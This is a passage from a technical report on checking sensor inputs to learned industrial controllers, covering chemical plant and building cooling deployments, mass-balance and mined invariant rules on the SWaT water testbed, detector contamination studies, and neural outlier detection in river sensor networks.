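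Yokogawa used Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, a reinforcement learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The algorithm first learned by trial and error on a simulator of the plant. Operators then entered its recommendations into the control system themselves. After further safety preparations, the algorithm controlled the valves directly.

The practical example the Council published in March 2021 covers the second stage. The component's inputs include the feed to the column, temperatures and the amounts of material produced. The developers trained it on simulated data and tested it on a year of real plant data. An operator judged from experience whether each recommendation was appropriate, but this check ended when the component began to move the valves itself. Because the guidelines are generally stricter for components that act directly,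 the assessment of the advisory version could not simply be reused.

Direct control lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reported that rain and snow changed the air temperature sharply during the test, but the product still met its specifications. A new version of the model started in April, after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had officially adopted the algorithm after almost a year of operation. By then, JSR's synthetic rubber business had become ENEOS Materials. The company account says steam use fell by 40%, but does not describe the comparison period. Plant staff say that the component works within 5% of the target liquid level, and they would like to reach 2%. The account says the component is still in routine use. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) adds that the algorithm runs on a separate computer, which exchanges data with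 the plant's control system. None of these documents gives the interval between valve adjustments.

The Council's example requires limits on the component's output but does not mention a detector for outlier inputs. A false level reading could therefore lead to a wrong valve position within those limits. The plant would then depend on its safety instrumentation and on the operators, who can stop the component and return to normal operation.

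Before the learned controller was introduced, a skilled operator ran this column by adjusting two valves while watching the level. The fallback therefore depends on a skill that operators no longer practise every day. ENEOS developed its own system because experienced operators were becoming scarce, so it has the same problem on a larger scale. Regular periods of manual control would maintain the skill but give up some of the savings.

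### From data centres to commercial buildings

DeepMind and Google ran the building project with the equipment company Trane. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report tests at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They describe the core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, with important differences. Cooling demand changes with occupancy in a commercial building, while in a data centre it is fairly stable. The building version also controls several chillers, the machines that cool the circulating water, and must satisfy many more constraints. The building tests therefore do not show how well the data-centre version performs.

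*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out predictive control. The survey does count the building tests, but as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Whether the data-centre system uses reinforcement learning or predictive control matters little for outlier inputs, because either kind of controller can choose a bad setting when its model makes a wrong prediction.

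In the buildings, the learned component received 50 measurements every five minutes, selected by engineers from 176. It had one minute to recommend up to 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water, the flow through the pumps and the number of cooling towers in use. Conventional controllers in the plant then worked to reach these settings. Hand-written rules determined the number of running chillers, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once in two hours and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

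The fallback was the building's earlier controller, a set of hand-written rules called the Sequence of Operations. The learned component and the earlier controller alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads and found energy savings of about 9% at the campus and 13% at the complex. This comparison is much stronger evidence than the statements from the chemical plants because both controllers ran in the same season on the same equipment. The engineers had also tuned the earlier controller beforehand, which made it harder to improve on.

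### Discarding settings when the networks disagree

The component contained ten neural networks with the same structure. Each started from different random values and received the training data in a different order. For any proposed combination of settings, every network predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements would reach. The component retrained the networks every day on the data collected so far.

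At each step the software generated about 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 fixed constraints on the settings. It then kept a combination a only if, for each constrained measurement with an upper limit u,

μ(a) + α σ(a) ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and α is a factor that the developers set to 1. The standard deviation measures how much the networks disagree. It tends to be larger for situations that are rare in the training data.

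Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C), and the software compares two proposals:

- For the first, the networks predict a maximum of 44.2 °F on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The sum is 44.5, and the proposal stays.
- For the second, they predict 43.6 °F, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The sum is 45.5, and the software discards the proposal even though its average prediction is lower.

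From the remaining proposals, the software usually picked the one with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and that prediction's standard deviation. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 times a day, it subtracted the standard deviation instead, which favoured uncertain proposals that might save energy. These experiments widened the training domain, but they also deliberately moved the plant towards less familiar states. The limits on the constrained measurements still applied.

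This method can also detect outlier inputs, although its main purpose is to choose among settings. All 100,000 proposals share the same 50 sensor readings. If an unusual reading makes the networks disagree strongly about every proposal, the software may discard all the proposals and return control to the Sequence of Operations. The penalty on energy use does not protect against such a reading, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged.

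The protection has gaps. If the average prediction is well below the limit, a proposal can pass despite strong disagreement between the networks. For example, an average of 39 °F with a standard deviation of 4 °F gives only 43 °F. A margin of one standard deviation is also small. If prediction errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, a proposal at the boundary would still break the limit 16% of the time. Luo and colleagues tolerated small violations, which is easier to justify for comfort in a building than for pressure in a reactor. The networks' predictions can also be similar but wrong, as Rocha and colleagues found for ensembles on distant inputs.

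The networks in this project agreed on a wrong answer for a different reason, and the project nearly failed as a result. The Sequence of Operations had kept many settings constant, so its records contained little information about their effects. Networks trained on these records learned to predict energy use from the sensor readings and ignored the settings. Their predictions fitted the data well, but ten networks that all ignore a setting will all predict that changing it has no effect.

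The developers found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. For example, they moved a chiller's set point up and down by 0.5 °F and checked the change in predicted energy use. Checking dozens of such relationships became the main test for deploying a new model. To improve the results, the developers selected the inputs for each group of predictions separately. They also trained only on data from the component's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the earlier controller.

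### A false reading on its way through the cooling system

While preparing the training data, the developers found missing values, physically impossible readings, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one value, and units that did not match those in the constraints. Similar problems occurred during operation. Automatic checks detected many of them, and the software filled short gaps in a sensor's readings with a recent value. Engineers discovered other problems only when they monitored the component closely or noticed that it had lost control of the plant.

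If a false reading passes these checks, it reaches all ten networks. The effect of a supply-water sensor stuck at 43 °F would depend on how heavily the networks' predictions depend on that sensor. The predictions might differ enough to trigger the fallback, or they might agree on the basis of the false reading and allow warmer settings.

The recommended settings then went to the building management system, which had its own safety checks and could modify a setting before passing it to the equipment. Such an external safety mechanism can block a set point outside the permitted range, which for chilled water at one site was 40 to 52 °F. A range limit alone would allow 50 °F even for a crowded building on a hot afternoon.

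Control also returned automatically to the earlier controller if a constrained measurement broke its limit by more than a tolerated amount. This is a useful last check when the model is wrong but the sensor is right. With the supply sensor stuck at 43 °F, however, the water could warm well past the 45 °F limit without triggering the check. Detecting the fault would require an independent sensor, such as the one at each chiller's outlet, which should read nearly the same as the supply sensor when only one chiller runs.

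In fact, they sometimes differed. At one point the outlet sensor read 2 °F higher than the supply sensor. The learned component used this difference to set a chiller to 47 °F while keeping the supply reading at 45 °F, the highest allowed. Luo and colleagues list this among the component's improvements because it saved energy without breaking the constraint.

The same behaviour creates a risk if a technician recalibrates the outlet sensor and removes the difference. A set point of 47 °F then produces a supply temperature of 47 °F, two degrees over the limit. The component may repeat this error until it has collected enough new data, so a correct repair can produce an outlier input. If the supply sensor was the faulty one, the water had been too warm all along. Telling the component's operators about every recalibration would let them suspend the component or check its predictions first.

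### Handing over without a jump

A fallback can cause a disturbance of its own if it starts from a very different setting. Control engineers call the remedy bumpless transfer. Many conventional controllers calculate their output as

u = K e + I

where e is the difference between the set point and the measurement, K is a fixed gain, and I is a term that accumulates past differences.

Suppose a learned component holds a heating valve 62% open while the temperature is 3 °C below the set point. The standby controller has a gain of 2 percentage points per degree. If its accumulated term had stayed at 40 since it last ran, it would set the valve to 2 × 3 + 40 = 46% on taking over, a sudden drop of 16 points. To prevent this, the standby controller continuously recalculates the term while it waits, so that its output matches the actual valve position. Here the term becomes 62 − 6 = 56, so the valve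 stays at 62% at the moment of transfer and moves gradually from there.

This works well for planned transfers, but an outlier input causes two difficulties. If a false reading has already led the learned component to open the valve to 95%, a smooth transfer starts at 95%. It may be safer to jump to a position from before the fault, or to a fixed safe one. If the standby controller uses the same faulty sensor, it starts at the right position but then drifts away from it. A reading 50 °C too low gives a difference of 53 °C instead of 3 °C. The calculation of I offsets this at first, but the controller then keeps opening the valve to remove a shortfall that does not exist.

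When a learned component recommends set points and conventional controllers operate the valves, those controllers keep running during the transfer. Only their targets change, and engineers can change these in steps. Going from 47 to 44 °F in steps of 0.5 °F every five minutes takes half an hour. Engineers need to check before deployment whether the process can wait that long.

Luo and colleagues limited how far their component could move each setting in one step, but they do not describe any smoothing when the earlier controller took over. With daily alternation, three months would involve about 90 planned handovers at each site. That is reasonable evidence that routine transfers worked, but little evidence about how a transfer would go during a sensor fault. They also excluded the first two hours after every handover from their comparison, because the effects of one controller carried over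 into the other's period, and those are the hours in which a poor transfer would have shown up.

After someone disabled the component by hand, a Trane operator had to flip a switch to restore it. This prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth while a reading hovers around a limit. The public accounts of the two chemical plants do not describe how control passes from the learned component to the operators or the conventional system.

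### Savings, stability and missing fault records

The results for all three projects concern normal operation with ordinary disturbances. ENEOS (2024) claims that its system kept the crude distillation unit stable under external disturbances, and Yokogawa makes a similar claim about weather disturbances. A controller that copes with a cold night can correct a real change in the process, but this is not evidence that it can recognise a frozen sensor, whose unchanging reading gives it nothing to correct. Yokogawa also defines its technology as able to respond "to a certain degree" to new situations, but does not publish a test of this ability.

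A short trial may also contain no serious outlier inputs. If they occurred at random once every 100 days on average, a two-day trial would have a 98% chance of containing none, and a 35-day trial would have a 70% chance. A year of operation would contain three or four on average. The long operation at ENEOS and at Yokkaichi may therefore provide valuable evidence, but only if someone recorded the faults and how the component responded.

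Luo and colleagues report that, at one site, the component satisfied each constraint about as often as the earlier controller did. They acknowledge that the tests were too short to measure the effect of each safeguard separately, so it is unknown how many violations the disagreement between networks prevented. Neither their paper nor the companies' public accounts of the chemical plants report a test with deliberately injected sensor faults, a count of fallback events, or an estimate of missed outliers.

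A simple count of fallbacks would include some that had nothing to do with outliers. The cooling component sometimes found no acceptable setting because the engineers had given it contradictory constraints. A useful record would include the cause of each fallback, the readings before it and the time until the plant was stable again.

The Yokkaichi plant could have started such a record during its 35-day test. Operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the component, because it moved the valves in ways they had not expected. The manager later attributed the calls to nervousness, and plant staff now say the component is 100% reliable. Yokogawa's account does not mention whether anyone stopped it, or whether any of the unexpected movements followed a bad reading.

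## Physical rules that check sensor readings in a water treatment plant

The Singapore University of Technology and Design runs a small water treatment plant, Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), that researchers can attack without endangering anyone's water supply. It purifies about five gallons of water a minute in six stages. The plant stores raw water, doses it with chemicals, filters it through fine membranes, destroys the remaining chlorine with ultraviolet light, removes dissolved impurities by reverse osmosis, and stores the clean water. Six programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers, read the sensors and switch the valves and pumps.

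A public dataset from SWaT contains the values of 51 sensors and actuators, recorded every second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for seven days. During the other four, researchers carried out 36 attacks that falsified readings or commands, some at a single point and others at several points in different stages.

The PLCs follow conventional logic, so the record does not show how a learned component would have responded. But a false reading is the same whichever software receives it, and a detector tested on this record has to check every second whether the readings are reliable. Input assurance requires the same check before data reach a learned component, where a delay in detection matters more. A false level reading in SWaT soon causes a PLC to open a valve or stop a pump, and a detector may respond only to that consequence, when a learned component would already have used the reading.

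### Six kinds of rule

Suppose a tank with a base of 1.5 m² has an inlet valve, an outlet pump, a flow meter on each pipe and two level sensors. Engineers could check its readings with six kinds of input-assurance rule. The limits here are invented:

| Kind of rule | Condition | False readings that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The level is between 250 and 1,000 mm | Any wrong value inside the limits |
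| Rate of change | The level changes by no more than 40 mm in a minute | A slow drift |
| Frozen value | The level reading does not stay exactly the same for five minutes | A stuck value with artificial noise added |
| Redundant sensors | The two level sensors agree within 10 mm | The same error in both sensors |
| Mass balance | The change in level matches inflow minus outflow | Level and flow readings altered to match |
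| Valve or pump state | When the inlet valve is shut, the inflow is below 0.05 m³/h | A false flow reading while the valve is open |

Water treatment plants often already have range limits that can be used to check sensor readings. *Challenges in Machine Learning based approaches for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (Ahmed, Raman and Mathur, 2020) explains that a storage tank has high and low set points for normal operation, and high-high and low-low set points at the boundaries. A rule based on the high and low set points catches more false readings than one based on the outer pair, but it also rejects correct readings when the tank level really does leave its normal range.

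The limit on the rate of change can be calculated from the equipment's capacity. If the inflow is at most 2.5 m³/h, the level in this tank cannot rise faster than about 28 mm a minute, so a limit of 40 mm a minute leaves room for noise. The software must divide the change in level by the time between samples, which can vary. When Ahmed and colleagues ran their detectors on the live plant, the interval changed with the load on the server. If two samples were ten minutes apart, a rule that assumed one minute would flag ordinary filling as a jump.

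A frozen-value rule flags a level sensor whose reading stays the same for too long, because ripples and electrical noise normally make the reading fluctuate. The time limit has to suit the instrument, since a sensor that reports whole centimetres may repeat a value for an hour in a still tank. If two sensors measuring the same level disagree, a third can show which one is faulty. Where there is only one sensor, software can estimate what it should read from the readings of neighbouring sensors.

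Rules about valves have to allow for the time a valve takes to move. *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* (Raman, Ahmed and Mathur, 2021) reports that the motorised inlet valve of SWaT's first tank took 7 to 9 seconds to open or close in the original data. A rule that expects zero flow as soon as the PLC sends the close command would raise a false alarm at every closure. A rule that waits ten seconds before checking the flow avoids these alarms.

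Range, rate and frozen-value rules check one sensor at a time. The other kinds of rule compare several signals, so they can detect inconsistent readings even when each reading is within its own limits.

### The mass balance of one tank

Water that enters the tank and does not leave it must raise the level. Over a time Δt, the level should change by

Δh = (Q_in − Q_out) Δt / A

where Q_in and Q_out are the inflow and outflow and A is the area of the base. With an inflow of 2.5 m³/h and an outflow of 2.0 m³/h:

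- net inflow: 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5 m³/h
- rise per hour: 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.333 m, or 333 mm
- rise per minute: 333 / 60 ≈ 5.6 mm

No instrument is exact, so the rule needs a tolerance. Suppose each flow meter is accurate to 2% and each level reading to 2 mm. The flow errors can add up to 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 m³/h, or 1 mm of level a minute and 10 mm over ten minutes. The errors in the level readings at the start and end can add another 4 mm. The rule should therefore accept a rise of 55.6 mm plus or minus 14 mm.

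If the rule checks the last ten minutes continuously, its response to a false reading depends on how fast the mismatch grows:

- A level sensor freezes. The mismatch grows by 5.6 mm a minute and exceeds 14 mm after two and a half minutes.
- The outflow meter drops to zero while the pump is running. The readings now imply a rise of 27.8 mm a minute, and the mismatch exceeds the tolerance in under a minute.
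- The inflow meter reads 2.4 m³/h instead of 2.5. The mismatch reaches only 11 mm, so the rule accepts the reading.
- The level sensor drifts downwards by 1 mm a minute. The mismatch never exceeds 10 mm in any ten-minute period, but after eight hours the reading is 480 mm too low. A controller that relies on it could let the tank overflow.

Checking over a longer period hardly helps detect the drift, because the flow errors accumulate too. Over one hour, the tolerance becomes 64 mm and the drift adds 60 mm, so the reading still passes. Better flow meters or calibration would help. If the flow meters' errors are steady, engineers can estimate them from past mismatches and subtract them, provided that someone has checked the level sensor independently for that period. Otherwise, the engineers may subtract the drift as well.

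Once calibration has made the flow errors small, a running sum known as CUSUM can detect the drift. Each minute the software adds the mismatch to the sum, subtracts a small allowance for ordinary errors, and raises an alarm if the total passes a limit. If the remaining flow errors are 0.2 mm a minute and the allowance is also 0.2 mm, a drift of 1 mm a minute adds between 0.6 and 1.0 mm to the sum each minute. The sum then passes a limit of 14 mm after 14 to 23 minutes. In tests on the live SWaT plant, Raman and colleagues applied CUSUM to the errors of forecasting models and detected attacks less than nine seconds after launch.

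If the mass balance fails, at least one of the three readings is wrong or the tank is leaking, but the check does not identify which. If the two level sensors still agree, a flow meter fault or a leak becomes more likely. Until someone finds the cause, a learned component should not rely on any of the three readings.

### Mining rules from the plant's log

Writing rules by hand takes time, and engineers make mistakes. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Palleti and colleagues, 2019) contains one such mistake. The paper explains that a tank's inlet valve should be open when the level is low, but the printed rule has "high" instead of "low". A detector with that rule would raise an alarm whenever the tank was full and the valve was properly shut.

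Feng and colleagues wanted software to find such rules in a log of normal operation. They call the rules invariants, meaning relations that hold whenever the plant works as designed. Their program first turns each second of the log into a set of simple statements, in three ways:

- For each valve or pump, it records the state, such as "pump on".
- For each sensor, it groups the changes from one second to the next into clusters. A tank level might have one cluster for filling, one for emptying and one for standing still. Each cluster is a normal distribution, and a statistical criterion that penalises complexity determines how many there are.
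- For each kind of switching event, such as a pump starting, it looks for a sensor value, or a linear relation between several sensors, that was nearly the same every time. This gives a threshold and two statements, "below" and "above".

The program then looks for combinations of the form "whenever X is true, Y is also true". If σ(X) is the share of seconds in which X holds, the condition is

σ(X and Y) / σ(X) = 1

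so a single exception in the log rules out the relation. A relation could still hold by chance if it rarely arises, so the program also requires

σ(X and Y) > max(γ × σ_min, θ)

where σ_min is the share of the rarest statement in the rule, and γ and θ are settings between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the inlet valve is shut for 40% of the log and the inflow is always near zero at those times. With γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.32, the rule needs a share above 36%, so the program keeps it. Finally, the program drops any rule that another rule makes redundant.

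Feng and colleagues mined rules from the first five days of the SWaT log. They used the next two days, when the plant was running normally, to choose the values of γ and θ that gave the most rules without flagging more than a set share of the seconds. A limit of 0.01% gave 5,805 rules and a limit of 0.1% gave 17,737, compared with the plant's 38 hand-written rules. Checking the larger mined set took 0.05 seconds per second of data, fast enough to run ahead of a learned component.

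They then tested the rules on the four days with attacks, along with a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings and raises an alarm when the error is large:

| Detector | Attack seconds flagged | Average over attack types | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 hand-written rules | 75.9% | 30.4% | 0.51% |
| 5,805 mined rules | 70.9% | 29.6% | 0.03% |
| 17,737 mined rules | 78.8% | 49.1% | 0.12% |
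| Neural network, strict threshold | 7.3% | 5.9% | 0.04% |
| Neural network, looser threshold | 62.1% | 10.3% | 0.57% |

The first two columns of figures differ because a few long attacks account for most of the attack seconds. The average over attack types weights each type equally, and by that measure even the best detector missed half of what it should have flagged.

The smaller mined set has about 150 times as many rules as the hand-written set but flagged slightly fewer attack seconds. It also raised fewer false alarms, with 26 flagged seconds per normal day compared with about 440 for the hand-written set. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to sensor noise. In a second testbed, for water distribution, a hand-written rule that required a valve to be off when a tank level was below 60 caused 55 false alarms. The mined version put the threshold at about 59.04 and caused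 none.

About 65% of the mined SWaT rules connect stages that are not neighbours, whereas engineers had written rules only for components in the same or neighbouring stages. Feng and colleagues report that the larger mined set detected 31 of the 36 attack types, against 15 for the hand-written rules, but they count a type as detected if the share of its seconds flagged is more than five times the false alarm rate. The larger mined set therefore has to flag only four seconds of a ten-minute attack, while the hand-written rules have to flag 16 because they raise more false alarms. The average share of seconds flagged across attack types rose from 30% to 49%, which is better evidence of an improvement because it does not depend on this definition.

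The mined rules' false alarm rates were also higher than on the two validation days, 0.03% instead of 0.01% for the smaller rule set. Ahmed and colleagues think a detector for a city's water plant should raise less than one false alarm in six months. At 0.03%, the smaller set would flag about 4,700 normal seconds in that time. Many of these would probably be consecutive and form a single alarm, but there would still be far more alarms than the target allows.

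Engineers also have to decide how far to trust mined rules that nobody has read. Reviewing 17,737 rules at one minute each would take more than seven working weeks. A hand-written mass balance can go through an ordinary safety review, but a mined rule is harder to assess because it may reflect physics, the PLC's program or only the operators' habits during those five days.

### Rules that include trends

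A water level of 600 mm can be normal while a tank is filling but abnormal just after the inlet valve has shut. *Anomaly detection using invariant rules in Industrial Control Systems* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds recent history to the mined rules. The program divides the last 128 seconds of a sensor's readings into straight segments. It classes flat segments by level (low, medium or high) and sloping ones by steepness. Each statement in a rule combines the present segment with the most recent segment of a different class, for example "high after a sharp rise".

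This produced 9,006 rules for SWaT. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the new rules flagged 82.3% of attack seconds, compared with 76.3% for Feng and colleagues' method. About 4% of the flagged seconds were false alarms, compared with 2% for the older method. Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as detected if the rules flagged more than 5% of its seconds. By that measure, the new rules detected 21 of the 36 attacks, and the older method detected 15. However, they used Feng and colleagues' strict settings, and the larger mined set might have done better.

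The gain in speed matters more for a learned component. The new rules detected 16 attacks without delay, against 8 for the older method. After three minutes, the new rules had detected 20 and the older method 19, so the trends mainly made detection earlier. Even with the new rules, 20 of the 36 attacks went undetected or were detected only after a delay, during which a component could act on manipulated data.

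The rules missed 15 attacks, 12 of which failed to achieve their purpose or had no physical effect on the plant. Zhu and colleagues mention this as an explanation for the misses, which is fair for plant security. But a false reading that does no harm through SWaT's conventional controllers could still make a learned component give a wrong output. In the other three attacks, tanks overflowed or ran low. The rules describe a sloping segment by its steepness and ignore how full the tank is, so they are weak where a simple level limit or a mass balance would help.

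Zhu and colleagues also drop a sensor from the analysis if its three strongest cycles all last longer than 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours), so no mined rule covers that sensor. Before engineers rely on such a rule set, they should check that every input to the learned component appears in at least one rule.

### Learned detectors on the same task

A learned detector can replace explicit rules, but it has its own training domain. Its performance outside that domain depends largely on whether its developers trained it on attacks or only on normal operation.

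Detectors trained on labelled attacks achieve the best published figures. One neural network that Raman and colleagues describe detected more than 99.93% of known attacks on SWaT without a false alarm, but it could not detect new ones. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) measured this weakness in *A False Sense of Security?*, using data from a laboratory gas pipeline with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. The data cover 35 types of attack in seven categories. They trained three detectors repeatedly, each time leaving out one category, and then tested the detectors on the omitted category.

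A random forest's detection rate fell from 97.8% to 2.2% for false commands that change the controller's parameters, and a neural network's fell from 90.3% to 6.3% for false commands that change the state of the equipment. Both models still detected almost every message with a malicious function code. The share of alarms that were correct hardly changed in any of these tests, so a plant that monitored only its false alarms would not notice the problem.

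Three of the attacks send random pressure values. When Kus and colleagues left these attacks out of training one at a time, the detectors still recognised the two that send absurd values, such as 6.9 × 10³¹. They missed many readings from the third, which mostly sends values within the normal range, such as 7.52. A range rule would also catch the absurd values and miss the ordinary ones, but it needs no training data and engineers know its limits in advance. Catching a false reading of 7.52 would require a rule that relates pressure to the state of the pump and valve.

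Detectors trained only on normal operation don't depend on known attacks, but they usually raise more false alarms. Raman and colleagues tried four common methods of this kind on SWaT data and found that between 35% and 64% of the alarms were false. They also trained a separate forecasting network for each flow meter and level sensor, and these networks detected about 99.91% of anomalies in those instruments without a false alarm. But the networks do not represent how the plant's components affect one another, so they can miss an attack that keeps each reading close to its forecast. They also cannot handle valves and pumps that are either on or off.

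Zhu and colleagues compared their rules with four neural detectors trained on normal data. The researchers set the detectors' alarm thresholds to get the best scores on the test data, which an operator could not do in practice. The detectors still found only 9 or 10 of the 36 attacks, mainly because they were less sensitive to changes in the state of valves and pumps. Rules handle these changes better because a state such as "pump off" has no noise and needs no threshold.

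Rules also help operators locate a problem. In the water distribution testbed, Feng and colleagues mined a rule that two particular pumps must be off whenever a third is off. It flagged 95% of the seconds in one attack that no hand-written rule could detect, and an operator who sees it broken knows to check those three pumps. An alarm based on the combined error of dozens of sensors doesn't identify which equipment to check.

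### Attacks hidden in the training data

All detectors trained on normal operation depend on the training log containing only normal records. It may contain others if someone mislabels the period of an attack, merges the wrong files or alters stored readings. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026), Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues tested how much this matters by training 11 detectors on SWaT data contaminated in three ways. They added randomly chosen attack records, added the attack records most similar to average normal operation, or added noise to some normal records. The number of affected records ranged from 1% to 10% of the original training data.

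They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (P) and the share of attack records detected (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With clean training data, a neural network that reconstructs sequences of readings had the highest score, 0.881. With 1% of random attack records in the training data, its score fell to 0.440. The scores of three detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.40. If a detector measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training record, five records of an attack are enough to make it treat that plant state as normal.

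The scores of four simpler detectors fell by at most 0.07 under any of the conditions. One of them uses principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the readings vary together, and a few false records barely change those directions. Its score was 0.813 with clean data and 0.768 in the worst case. A plant that cannot be sure its log is free of false records may therefore do better with a detector that scores lower than others on clean data.

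The size of the collapse probably depends on the test design. For ten of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the record at random by individual second, so neighbouring seconds of the same attack could appear in both the training and test data. An attack record added to the training data may then be nearly identical to one in the test data. Contamination with an old attack should make it less difficult to detect a quite different attack than a near-identical one. On the other hand, they set the alarm thresholds with clean, labelled data, which a plant with a contaminated log may not have. Added noise had little effect, but they tested only one strength.

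Ozbek and colleagues did not test rules mined from the plant's log. Feng and colleagues' mining method accepts only relations without exceptions, so a single false record can remove a rule, and five days of data at one record per second contain 432,000 records. Allowing a few exceptions could keep such rules, but Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that it also causes many more false alarms. The number rose from 1,783 with rules that held in all cases to 9,644 when they accepted rules that held in 99.9% of cases, and to 308,278 at 99.6%. A mass balance derived from the tank's dimensions does not depend on the log, although its tolerance may.

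### Consistent falsification and unfamiliar states

An attacker who understands a rule can satisfy it. In the example tank, the true level rises by 5.6 mm a minute. If the attacker holds the level reading constant and raises the outflow reading from 2.0 to 2.5 m³/h, the readings satisfy the mass balance exactly while the tank fills by a third of a metre every hour. Adding artificial noise to the level reading would satisfy the frozen-value rule as well. In their tests on the distribution network, Feng and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, an insider who knows the process, has access to the communication channels and can preserve the material balance.

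More rules make such an attack harder because the attacker has to falsify more readings. A meter further down the pipe would still show 2.0 m³/h, and the next tank would fill too slowly to match the false outflow reading. Rules that span several stages force the attacker to falsify readings in those stages too. But an attacker who controls every signal can replay an hour of recorded normal readings, which satisfy every rule. Raman and colleagues mention challenge-and-response defences, in which the system makes a small unpredictable change and checks that the readings change in response. A level switch on a separate cable also helps because an attacker on the plant network cannot alter its signal.

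Correct readings can also break a mined rule when the plant enters an unfamiliar state. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the public SWaT data do not show the behaviour of several backup pumps. If the log always shows the main pump running when the next tank is low, a mining program may turn this into a rule, which will fail when the backup pump takes over. The minimum share θ also prevents the program from learning rules about rare states. It was 8% even in the larger mined set, so a pump that ran for 5% of the log could not have a rule about what happens while it is on. A mass balance still holds when the backup pump runs, as long as the water passes through the same flow meter.

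A reading can satisfy the physical rules and still lie outside the learned component's training domain. Ahmed and colleagues fitted a model of a pH sensor that was accurate in the laboratory but had far larger errors in the live plant, because the incoming water had a different pH. Every valve, pump and tank could have been working correctly. A learned component that sets the chemical dose from such readings would receive an outlier input that no mass balance could reveal. A pH range taken from the training data would catch this case, but it would miss a new combination of pH, conductivity and flow in which each value is within its own training range.

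### Rules that no longer fit the plant

In the original SWaT data, the level in one tank stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm. During an exercise in 2020, operators let it vary between 250 and 1,000 mm. Raman and colleagues report that a detector based on the old data raised alarms even though the plant was working acceptably. In the five years between the original data and the exercise, the time the first tank's inlet valve took to open or close grew from 7–9 seconds to 12–15 seconds, which caused more false alarms.

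These changes would affect the six kinds of rule differently. The mass balance still holds in a new operating range because the area of the tank is the same. A level limit copied from old data no longer applies, but engineers can have the rule read the current set points from the PLC. They then have to protect those set points, since an attacker who changes them would also change the rule.

Raman and colleagues recommend that detectors update themselves at regular intervals and start retraining automatically when the data change. This would remove many false alarms, but an attacker who shifts a reading slowly enough could then get the detector to accept false values as normal. Ozbek and colleagues list unsafe retraining as one way that training data become corrupt. It is safer for the software to propose a new limit and for an engineer to approve it after finding the reason for the change.

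The engineer could extend the rule's waiting time for the ageing valve from 10 to 16 seconds. This would stop the false alarms, but a false flow reading after the valve closes could go unchecked for six seconds longer. The alternative is to repair the valve and keep the 10-second limit.

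## Telling a faulty sensor from a real event in environmental monitoring

If a river gauge's reading suddenly jumps by 60 cm, the gauge may have failed or a flood may have arrived. A filter that treats every jump as a fault will delete flood readings, which are the most important ones to keep. The same problem arises when a chemical spill changes the conductivity of the water, or when a factory suddenly draws much more power.

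*Ensuring Reliable Measurements in Remote Aquatic Sensor Networks* (Jesus, Oliveira and Casimiro, 2014) explains that flood decisions rely on forecasts and on an extensive network of water sensors, which outside disturbances can disrupt. *Using machine learning for dependable outlier detection in environmental monitoring systems* (Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira, 2021) proposes a method called ANNODE (Artificial Neural Networks Outlier Detection). It predicts each reading from the sensor's own past readings and from neighbouring sensors, decides whether a surprising reading is a fault, and replaces it if so. The method comes from Jesus's doctoral research. *A dependability framework for WSN-based aquatic monitoring systems* (Jesus, 2019) describes it step by step and reports the tests discussed below.

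Jesus defines an event as a physical phenomenon that affects a wide area, such as heavy rain. A local disturbance, such as an animal next to one sensor, counts as a fault. He calls this definition convenient because it lets engineers separate faults from events by comparing several sensors, but he acknowledges that what counts as an event depends on the application. A small spill that reaches only one sensor would be a fault by this definition, so a plant that has to detect such spills needs sensors close together.

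Faults and events can also coincide. Jesus includes a record of a sensor that malfunctioned during and after severe weather, when a flood warning system most needs its readings.

### Three predictions for every reading

ANNODE has three neural networks for each sensor. One predicts the next reading from the sensor's last 60 readings, another from the recent readings of neighbouring sensors, and the third from both. The networks learn from almost a year of data without known faults.

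The software then compares the measured value m with each prediction p by calculating the squared error

e = (p − m)²

To find out which errors are normal, Jesus collected each network's prediction errors over about seven further weeks of correct data and fitted a probability distribution to them. The distribution gives F(e), the share of errors that should be smaller than e. With a threshold of 0.9985, a reading differs significantly from a prediction if its error is larger than 99.85% of normal errors.

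The decision depends on which predictions differ significantly from the reading:

| Predictions that differ | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal operation | Accept |
| Own past | An event that the neighbours also show | Accept |
| Neighbours | A faulty neighbour | Accept |
| Own past and combined | An event that has changed all the readings | Accept |
| Neighbours and combined | An event at the neighbours, or a severe fault in one of them | Accept |
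| All three | A fault in this sensor | Replace |

Jesus considers the two remaining combinations unlikely. The rule favours real events, since a single matching prediction is enough to save a reading.

### One gauge jumps, then all three

Suppose three river gauges report the water level every six minutes. All three have read about 2.00 m for hours, and a difference of more than 0.10 m from a prediction is significant. Gauge A then reads 2.60 m. The predictions in this example are invented:

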